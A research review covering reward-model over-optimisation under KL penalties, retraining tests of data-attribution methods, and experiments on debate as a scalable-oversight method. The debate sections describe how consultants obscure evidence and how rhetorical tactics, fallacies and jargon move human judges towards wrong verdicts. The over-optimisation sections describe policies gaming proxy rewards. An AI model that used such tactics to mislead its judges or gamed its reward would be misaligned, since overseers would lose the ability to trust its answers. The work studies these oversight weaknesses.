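Whether the penalty limits over-optimisation is hard to test directly, because people would have to judge answers at every stage of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) replaced the people with a large, fixed "gold-standard" reward model and treated its score as the true reward. They used this model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and checked the gold-standard score along the way.

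The proxy score kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, a simple curve fitted the gain in gold-standard score:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy reward model and its dataset. The square root is natural because, for small changes to a policy, the largest possible gain in an average score is proportional to √KL. The term with b describes the loss from over-optimisation. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero when d is e times larger, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 with a divergence of 20 nats and returns to zero at 148 nats.

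Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling. Its scores followed a curve of a different form, and it needed less divergence than reinforcement learning both to improve the score and to over-optimise it. Larger policies started out better and gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold-standard scores peaked at about the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold-standard scores was similar.

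*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy reached at a given KL divergence, but didn't measurably improve the gold-standard score at that divergence. A developer could have got the same gold-standard score by training without a penalty and stopping at the same divergence. A penalty can still make a run settle at some divergence instead of continuing to drift, but the developer still has to determine which divergence is best.

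The optimal-policy theorem is consistent with this. The optimum under a KL penalty has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence from the reference, so a penalised run should gain more proxy reward for a given divergence. The theorem doesn't cover true reward, which didn't benefit from the penalty in this experiment. A gradient error is an unlikely explanation, since Gao and colleagues put the penalty in the reward, where k1, the usual estimator at the time, gives the correct gradient.

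### Later results

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, which have no separate proxy reward. It used GPT-4's comparisons of the models' answers with human-written ones as the true reward. The same curve fitted the win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the win rate at each divergence, but over-optimisation continued and may have got worse.

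The 2026 runs by Zhang, Li and colleagues showed the same rise and collapse under a KL penalty, but they used heavy-tailed rewards, for which the penalty can fail even in theory. Lambert writes that this pattern recurs in RLHF training runs, with the training reward continuing to climb while other evaluations peak and then decline.

A policy can also over-optimise a reward that contains no errors. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with known answers. The share of correct answers in training kept rising, but accuracy on AIME 2024 problems peaked and then fell. The policy had learned habits that worked on the training problems but didn't carry over to new ones.

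They took the version of the model from just before the decline, made it the reference, and continued training from it with KL penalties of different strengths (β). Without a penalty, accuracy fell immediately. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it improved briefly and then fell. At β = 1, it neither fell nor improved. Even 0.1, which did not prevent the decline, is 100 times the value DeepSeek used for R1. When the penalty was for distance from the original base model instead, accuracy fell quickly.

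Huang and colleagues attribute the failure of weak penalties to the direction of the intended divergence. If the reference uses ten solution methods equally often and the policy uses only one, KL(π‖π_ref) is just 2.3 nats. The policy can therefore discard nine methods with little penalty, including the ones that would have worked on new problems. A strong penalty prevents this but also discourages changes that would improve the policy.

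This explanation fits some of their runs better than others. Their main experiments put k3 in the loss, which on average follows the swapped divergence, and that divergence grows without limit as a policy drops one of the reference's methods. The results were similar with k2, which follows the intended direction token by token, so the direction may not be the main cause. Another possible explanation is sampling. If the policy has reduced a token's probability from 10% to one in a million, the k3 estimate for that token would be about 100,000, but the token would be sampled only about once in a million draws. In most training runs, it would never be sampled, so the penalty would not reflect its disappearance.

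Huang and colleagues' method, ARMOR, adds a correct answer from the reference model to every group of training answers, so that the policy keeps seeing methods it might otherwise drop. It also replaces the KL penalty by optimising a mixture of the policy and the reference. The added answers account for the stability. Accuracy rose higher than before but eventually collapsed when the mixture was used alone, whereas it stayed stable but levelled off lower with only the added answers. On AIME problems from 2025, ARMOR raised the accuracy of the best earlier version from 15.2% to 18.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 28.1% to 34.5% for Qwen3-8B. The gains were larger on the 2024 problems, but those are a less fair test because Huang and colleagues had used them to choose which versions to report. They give no theorem showing that ARMOR will keep working over longer training.

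### What a simulated true reward cannot show

A simulated true reward lets researchers measure over-optimisation exactly, but only relative to the model that supplies the reward. The gold-standard model and its proxies are networks of the same kind, and may share weaknesses that people don't have. If both score confident wrong answers too highly, the experiment will count an increase in those answers as an improvement. GPT-4's judgements have the same problem. A fall in the gold-standard score is also ambiguous far from the reference model, because the gold-standard model is scoring unfamiliar text and may be wrong.

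The gold-standard model also scores every answer by a single standard, whereas people disagree. A developer therefore can't use the fitted constants to determine how many nats of KL divergence are safe with real users. Answer checkers remove the need for a simulated judge, but they work only for tasks with checkable answers. The runs that compared k1 with k3 used such checkers, so they don't show how much the wrong gradient matters when the reward is faulty.

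Finally, the curves describe average scores. If a policy gives one disastrous answer in 10,000, and the gold-standard model scores that answer 100 points lower than usual, the average falls by only 0.01. A penalty could therefore make such answers much rarer, or fail to, without visibly changing the curve.

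## Retraining tests of influence estimates

Researchers can check an influence estimate by removing the data, retraining the model and comparing the result with the estimate. This check is firmer than one against a simulated true reward, which may not match what people want.

### Three designs

The oldest test is to leave out one training example, retrain, and compare the actual change in loss on a test example with the predicted change. As Mlodozeniec and colleagues pointed out, the actual change can be too small to distinguish from the variation between random seeds, which determine the starting parameters and the order of the data. Continuing training from the finished model reduces that variation, but the extra training also changes the loss.

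Removing many examples at once produces a larger effect. To calculate the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a researcher draws random subsets of the data, retrains once without each subset, and adds up the influence scores of the removed examples to get a prediction for each run. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, averaged over test examples. Suppose five runs gave these results for one test example:

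| Subset removed | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The predictions swap A with B and D with E. Four ranks are off by one, so the score is 1 − 6 × 4/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Random guesses would do at least this well about one time in 15, so a convincing test needs many more runs. Multiplying every prediction by 100 wouldn't change the score, so a high LDS shows that the order of the effects is right but doesn't show that their sizes are.

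Variation between seeds also limits the LDS. If outcomes vary as much between seeds as between subsets, even perfect predictions of each subset's average outcome would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the outcomes of single runs. Averaging ten runs per subset would raise this to 0.95 but take ten times as much compute.

In the third design, a researcher removes all training data with a certain property, such as every sentence that states a particular fact, and confirms that the retrained model has lost the corresponding ability. An influence method passes the test if, when applied to the original model, it ranks the removed data near the top. A change of random seed can also cause the retrained model to lose the ability by chance, which makes the ability seem to depend on the removed data when it doesn't.

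### Early leave-one-out results

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining for networks of increasing size. For a tiny network that classified irises, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. Both correlations on digits are for the test image with the highest loss.

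On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted that retraining was a reliable standard at this scale. To measure the effect of an image, they had continued training for two epochs (passes through the data) without it. But continuing for two epochs with every image included lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of a single training image. They suggested removing groups of images instead.

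These results showed that researchers couldn't assume influence functions would work on deep networks, but they didn't explain why the functions failed. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause still unclear and re-examined the validation procedures. Bae and colleagues had already traced much of the mismatch to the formula, which estimates a different quantity from the one retraining measures.

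### Differentiating through training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the problem of results varying with the random seed by fixing every random choice in training and estimating how that one run would have gone with different data. Retraining on the different data then gives a single correct result to compare with the estimate.

The MAGIC method gives each training example a weight, which is 1 in the actual run and 0 if the example is absent. It calculates the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to all the weights at once. To do this, it starts from the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters and works backwards through training, reloading the saved state at each step. At each step it adds the effect of each example in the batch, then calculates how the final test loss depends on the parameters one step earlier. The calculation doesn't require the final parameters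 to be at a minimum of the training loss, and it doesn't use an inverse Hessian.

In the earlier example of unrolled differentiation, with the observations 1, 2, 3 and 10, the derivative after three steps predicts that removing the 10 will lower the estimate by 1.69, with 0.31 coming from the first step, 0.50 from the second and 0.88 from the third. Retraining without the 10, with the other weights unchanged, lowers the estimate by 1.99. The predicted and actual changes differ because the derivative, though exact, gives only a straight-line approximation of the effect of removing an observation completely.

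This approximation works well when little data is missing. With a random 1% removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B after instruction tuning. Earlier methods, including EK-FAC, scored about 0.25 for the image classifier and no better than chance for Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the earlier methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude. MAGIC's scores declined as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%.

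Each test example requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. For a single test image, this was still 20 to 100 times faster than the earlier methods, but the earlier methods' running time hardly grows with the number of test examples. Training also has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights change the derivative only slightly, and many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. A simple workaround is to use the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the scores then leave out all the data from before that point.

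The scores describe a single training run, so a developer deciding which data to leave out of the next run would have to average them over several seeds, repeating the full computation for each.

### Lower costs and longer runs

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the cost when there are many test examples. One backward pass can measure a weighted combination of test examples as easily as a single one, so they measure a few well-chosen combinations and estimate the individual scores from those. They tested the method that does this best, SPELL, on 500 test examples, using 300 retrained models with 1% of the data removed:

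| Backward passes | LDS, image classifier | LDS, 92-million-parameter language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using a fifth of the passes therefore preserves only about half of the score. With 100 passes, a second method, MAGE, reproduced MAGIC's scores for the image classifier much more closely, with a relative error of 16%, but its LDS was just 0.34. The relative error depends mostly on the test examples with the largest influences, while the LDS counts every test example equally.

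Long training runs are a greater obstacle. *MathaMAGICal* applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million parameters that learned arithmetic from scratch. The backward gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10^53, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Clipping the gradient made the scores finite, but the LDS was 0.17 for one seed and 0.22 for the other. With 12 retrained models per seed, these values could not be distinguished from chance.

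MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training. On a model with 152 million parameters, it estimated influence over four windows of 100 steps each, starting from checkpoints before, during and after the model learned to solve the test problems. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three.

Rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to other runs. When the seed, batch size or optimiser changed, the correlation between rankings of the same blocks was at most 0.09. The pattern across kinds of data was more stable, with worked examples and basic arithmetic facts consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

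The paper then deleted each of four kinds of arithmetic data in turn and continued training. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletion. It solved 126 without basic facts, 139 without code traces and about 144 without verbal procedures. The resulting losses ranked in the same order as the influence scores, but four items would match by chance once in 24 times. The worked examples also had the same format as the test, so deleting them may have removed practice with the format as well as the arithmetic.

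### Finding a property that was removed

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, and tested whether influence methods find the sentences behind a known ability. They chose four grammatical phenomena:

- Quantifiers after "there": "there are few cars" is correct, but "there are all cars" is not.
- Reflexive pronouns: a boy can hurt "himself" but not "herself".
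- Word order in questions: "which girls ran?" is correct, but "which ran girls?" is not.
- Negative polarity items, such as "anymore", which usually need a negation like "not".

For each phenomenon, they trained one model on the full data and another without the sentences that a grammatical filter matched. They counted a test pair as dependent on those sentences if the full model preferred the correct version and the filtered model didn't. For the two largest amounts of data, removal reduced accuracy to about chance or below for every phenomenon except quantifiers after "there". Accuracy on polarity items, for example, fell from 86% to 54% for the largest model.

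They also tested factual relations, such as which city is the capital of which country, with one model trained on general text and another on Wikipedia. For each fact the full model knew, they removed sentences that named both entities. They also removed most sentences that named only one, unless that entity was very common.

They then scored five million sentences with three methods. GradSim compares gradients and ignores curvature, TrackStar estimates curvature from compressed gradients, and K-FAC uses the factored approximation that EK-FAC refines. Each sentence's score was its influence on the correct answer minus its influence on the wrong one. They compared the results with BM25, a standard keyword search. For the models trained on the most data, the share of the top ten sentences that had the removed property was:

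| Property | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Negative polarity items | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general text | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. Reflexives were easy for keyword search, because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the pronoun. Facts were harder, because subtracting the wrong answer's score left only the correct answer's name to search for. Keyword search did much better on facts when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct answer's score, without subtracting the wrong answer's. An investigator would usually have to rank them that way, since a real output doesn't come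 with a matched wrong version. But for reflexives and polarity items, the influence methods needed the wrong version to find the right sentences.

The highest recovery rate was for the ability that depended least on the removed sentences. Removing sentences with quantifiers after "there" had a large effect only on models with little training data, perhaps because the filter missed some cases. A method can therefore find sentences that resemble examples of an ability even when the model would have learned the ability without them.

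Chance may also explain some of the changes in the factual results. On general text, removal lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, or about 22 of the 601 facts that appeared often enough for the model to learn. The filtered model missed 52 facts that the full model knew, so it must have gained about 30 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, a model trained on text that never mentions Warsaw may be more likely to name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. But the two models also saw their data in different orders, and there was only one run of each. No method could find sentences responsible for gains or losses that arose by chance.

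### Retraining without the most influential sentences

Many of the top sentences that lacked the target property were still related to it. For "the boy hurt himself", a related sentence might be "the boy hurt his knee". Retraining can show whether such sentences were ranked highly by mistake or whether the model learned from them as indirect evidence.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested influence estimates by retraining models with 67 million parameters. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it and ranked the rest with EK-FAC. They then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained. For comparison, they removed the same number of random sentences with matching lengths and similar word frequencies. They repeated this for five starting points, and each retrained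 model kept the starting parameters and data order of its original.

Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 phenomena at all five starting points. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It was also larger than the loss from removing the sentences keyword search ranked highest. The effects were specific to each phenomenon. Compared with the original models, removing a phenomenon's own evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's evidence lowered it by 0.3.

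Related sentences that count as misses in a property-removal test may be real causes. Dai and colleagues caution that the scores don't predict how large the effect of retraining will be. The largest losses were generally for phenomena the models had barely learned.

### Fine-tuning and rewritten answers

Removal has worked less well in fine-tuning. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters learn to decline unanswerable questions. They ranked the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, then retrained the models after deleting or double-weighting the top and bottom 2.5%. Neither change worked reliably better than making the same change to random examples, and some effects went in the wrong direction.

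They then kept the selected questions but rewrote the answers to either decline or attempt a response. This strongly changed the models' behaviour in both directions, more than rewriting random examples did. They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in one 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the model's safety scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and WJB-Harmful, a set of harmful jailbreak prompts. "Top-ranked" examples are those whose influence scores predicted that they strengthened refusal.

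| Change to the training data | HarmBench | WJB-Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.792 |
| Delete top-ranked examples | 0.825 | 0.784 |
| Delete random examples | 0.806 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight of top-ranked examples | 0.816 | 0.779 |
| Double the weight of random examples | 0.853 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite top-ranked answers against refusal | 0.416 | 0.334 |
| Rewrite random answers against refusal | 0.631 | 0.346 |

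According to the influence scores, deleting the top-ranked examples should have weakened refusal more than random deletion, and doubling their weight should have strengthened it, but neither happened. Rewriting answers had a large effect, but on WJB-Harmful it hardly mattered which examples were rewritten. Rewriting the top-ranked answers in favour of refusal raised the HarmBench score only to 0.859 and made the model refuse more harmless requests.

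Rewriting an example gives it a new gradient, which the influence formula does not predict. The experiment therefore supports using influence scores to choose which examples to edit, but not the formula's prediction of what happens when an example is removed.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, also found that removal had little effect. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 25,000 documents, then removed the 10% or 25% that seemed most responsible for a behaviour and retrained. For most of the seven behaviours they tested, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid, this worked no better than removing documents at random, with refusal the main exception. It made little difference whether they chose the documents using EK-FAC, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, or another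 language model that read them.

Since such different methods all failed, faulty influence estimates can't be the whole explanation. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these behaviours before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Dai and colleagues instead trained their models from scratch, so a model retrained without a sentence had never seen it.

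### The costliest approximations

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured where methods that follow the training path lose accuracy. Most of these methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step is proportional to the current gradient. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which also uses running averages of past gradients and scales the step separately for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both with retraining that omitted one example from one step:

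| Model | Learning rate | Correlation assuming SGD | Correlation using AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

For GPT-2 and Llama, using the right optimiser roughly doubled the correlation. Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation, which becomes less accurate at higher learning rates and over longer stretches of training. For the digit classifier at the highest learning rate, this error was large enough to keep the correlation low even with the right optimiser.

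Ignoring the training path altogether can reduce accuracy even more. When *MathaMAGICal* compared gradients at a single checkpoint, the LDS was close to zero, while MAGIC scored between 0.57 and 0.99 on the same retrained models. Refining the curvature estimate matters much less in language models. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC raised average recovery on grammar only from 55.9% to 56.1%, although Hong and colleagues had found the same correction important in small image networks.

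### Uses that the tests support

Influence scores are a reasonable way to choose training examples for a person to inspect. The top of the ranking matters most for this, and Basu and colleagues found that in a small network the estimates were much more accurate there than lower down. Other tools may work better, however. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless ones, and had each method choose 6,000 to remove. EK-FAC caught 71% of the bad documents, and removing its choices lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to 12.2%, hardly better than the 13.9% after random removal. A language model that read the documents caught 97%, and the misaligned answers disappeared. But it had a description of what to look for, so influence scores may be more useful when nobody knows what the responsible data look like.

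Only exact differentiation has accurately predicted the effects of removing training data, and only when little data was removed from a fixed run that was short or began from an existing model. No one has shown such accuracy for the full pretraining of a large language model.

To show that particular training documents cause a behavior, researchers have to remove them, retrain the model with several seeds, and compare the results with those from removing random documents, as Dai and colleagues did. Even then, the behavior may not come from any particular set of documents. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 only on coding problems, it still told users that their feelings were valid, though less often.

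## Experiments with debate judges

Researchers can test debate by asking questions with known answers and counting how often a judge who doesn't know the answer picks the right one. Most of these experiments use debaters that haven't been trained to debate. They show whether the debater arguing for the correct answer has an advantage and how reliable the judges are. A few experiments also train the debaters to win, as Irving and colleagues originally proposed.

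### Judges who cannot see the text

In the usual design, a judge chooses between a right answer and a wrong one, and one debater argues for each. Researchers compare this with consultancy, where a single expert, the consultant, argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. A judge who always believes the consultant will therefore be right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Consultancy represents the worst case of RLHF, in which people can't tell true answers from ones that only sound true.

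*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people in every role. The judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, had the full text and could reveal short quotations, at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, even though the debates were about a third shorter. With GPT-4 as the expert, debate did no better than consultancy.

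The theorems assume that both debaters play optimally, but these debaters didn't. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate before the debaters could answer the judge's final reasoning. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues expected debate to improve and consultancy to get worse as AI systems got better at arguing, because more skilful debaters would miss less and more skilful consultants would obscure more.

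Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and the prediction held. To make an expert more persuasive, they generated many versions of each argument (16 in the main tests) and had a model pick the most convincing. As the experts became more persuasive, AI judges grew more accurate after debates and less accurate after consultancies. Debaters were also more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall skill. The original proposal's central assumption, that refuting a lie is easier than lying, was therefore true at least for these questions.

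The share of correct verdicts was as follows. The last figure for people comes from the dataset's own annotators.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 89% |

Hiding the text from the judge makes debate look better than it would in most of the situations it is meant for. A judge who hasn't read the story lacks facts, and the debaters can supply them. Khan and colleagues' software marked every quotation that matched the text, and they told judges to trust only those. If the question is whether the captain survives the voyage, one verified quotation about the captain's funeral may settle it without the judge having to be good at weighing arguments, because the dishonest debater can't invent a verified quotation to counter it. The unaided judge also starts close to 50% accuracy,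 which leaves a lot of room for improvement. In the debate theorems, by contrast, the judge has access to the whole question and lacks only the time or ability to answer it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared three tasks in which only the debaters could read an article with six that had no hidden article, including maths, logic and science questions. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. When the article was hidden, judges did better with debate than without help, but not better than judges who could read the article. When the judge saw everything the debaters saw, a judge weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from debate.

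Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Letting the AI system choose its answer gives a fairer comparison. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, a judge who always believes it is also right 80% of the time. In this version, judges believed a lone consultant as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts would have reinforced its mistakes. When a second debater argued the other side, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected slightly more right ones.

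### People who already hold a view

Real judges often have an opinion before they hear any argument. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), asked people with differing beliefs to assess claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right.

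Carro, Mester and colleagues used less familiar topics for the human experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in which 507 people acted as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, and arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a false general belief. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, is likely to accept a false statement about how the United States regulated them. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a statement, taking three turns each of at most 100 words. The judges were not experts, but no information was hidden from them.

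Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate (38 of 92 judges correct) to 57.6% after it (53 of 92). With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. These results are good evidence that debate corrected some false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it beats consultancy, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower and the final nine-point difference between two groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

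Combining the verdicts of several judges helped. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, and a simple majority vote reached 62.5%. For comparison, three independent jurors who were each right 61% of the time would reach the right majority about 66% of the time. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further. These results fit the theoretical case for juries.

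AI judges benefited much less. Without any planted beliefs, they started out far more accurate than people:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so the debaters had little to tell them. They also think debate may work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but not so weak that it can't follow them. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability and Gemma too far below them. Human judges don't fit this pattern easily, since the gap between them and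 the debaters was presumably the largest.

When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy was 13.1% before the debate and 8.1% after it. Some other models did correct themselves under the same kind of instruction, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rising from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the instruction was both to adopt a viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong, so a model that held its position may have been following the first part of the instruction.

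### Rhetoric that moves human verdicts

The debate theorems assume the judge's final answer is correct, or at least free of errors that a debater can exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this assumption with detective stories. Two AI debaters accused different suspects, one of whom was guilty, and 369 people each read one debate and judged who was guilty. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic: putting a favourable claim early, writing at greater length, using fallacies such as false dilemmas, or adding technical jargon. The researchers assigned each tactic sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent person.

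The tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59% when it used a tactic and 41% when its opponent did. The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues tried them on six AI judges. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of these judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, so the average rhetorical trick would probably have a smaller effect than the ones people saw. But training would also select tactics that work, over many more attempts. If both debaters learned the same tactics, the effects might cancel out, but the theorems don't guarantee this.

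Only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulated side. They voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive or opportunity. Neither comparison shows that a warning or a checklist would help, because people who notice manipulation may be better judges anyway.

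Accuracy was also much higher when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. However, they used only four stories, and the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The difference could also arise because the two mysteries in which the accuser spoke first were easier.

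### When a critic helps an AI judge

Training would need far more verdicts than people can give, so most developers would use an AI judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked when debate helps a weaker model recognise whether a stronger one has solved a problem. One copy of the stronger model proposes a solution. A second copy, the critic, decides whether to agree and explains why. The weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then gives a verdict. In the comparison setup, there is no critic and the proposer defends its own solution. Neither setup requires a model to argue for an answer it considers wrong.

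The judge's score is its macro-F1, the average of two scores between 0 and 1 for how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions. This penalises a judge that calls every solution correct. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.38.

The last column below shows how often the judge worked through the solution itself in debates where it reached a correct verdict. In the rest of these debates, it mostly summarised what the debaters wrote.

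| Debater and judge | Task | Solution only | After consultancy | After debate | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 53% |

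Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge. In all five pairings, the model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage wasn't enough for debate to help. The judge also had to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. With gpt-oss, the judge checked solutions 82% of the time after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate, as if a second opinion made checking unnecessary. The theorems assume stronger debaters and a judge that checks the disputed point, but a developer can measure both before relying on debate. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish the rule. A better critic and a more careful judge also always occurred together, so the results can't separate their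 effects.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update, added maths problems. For the larger Qwen pair, the scores were 0.690 with debate, 0.535 with consultancy and 0.641 when the judge saw only the solution. For gpt-oss, they were 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 with only the solution. Debate with gpt-oss therefore beat consultancy only because consultancy made the judge worse.

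Even the judges that benefited did not weigh the arguments very independently. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of relevant cases that it identified, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often accepts the critic's view without evaluating it. If so, the benefit depends on the critic being honest, which is what debate is supposed to achieve.

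A reader of the update objected that macro-F1 favours debate because consultancy makes judges agree more often, and that a critic who is free to agree is just an assistant to the grader. Elasky and colleagues replied that debate also improved ordinary accuracy, by 10.8 points for the Gemini pair, 10.9 for the Opus pair and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code. They accepted the second objection. Their critics had no incentive to attack correct solutions, so the experiment provides little evidence about debaters that have an incentive to win.

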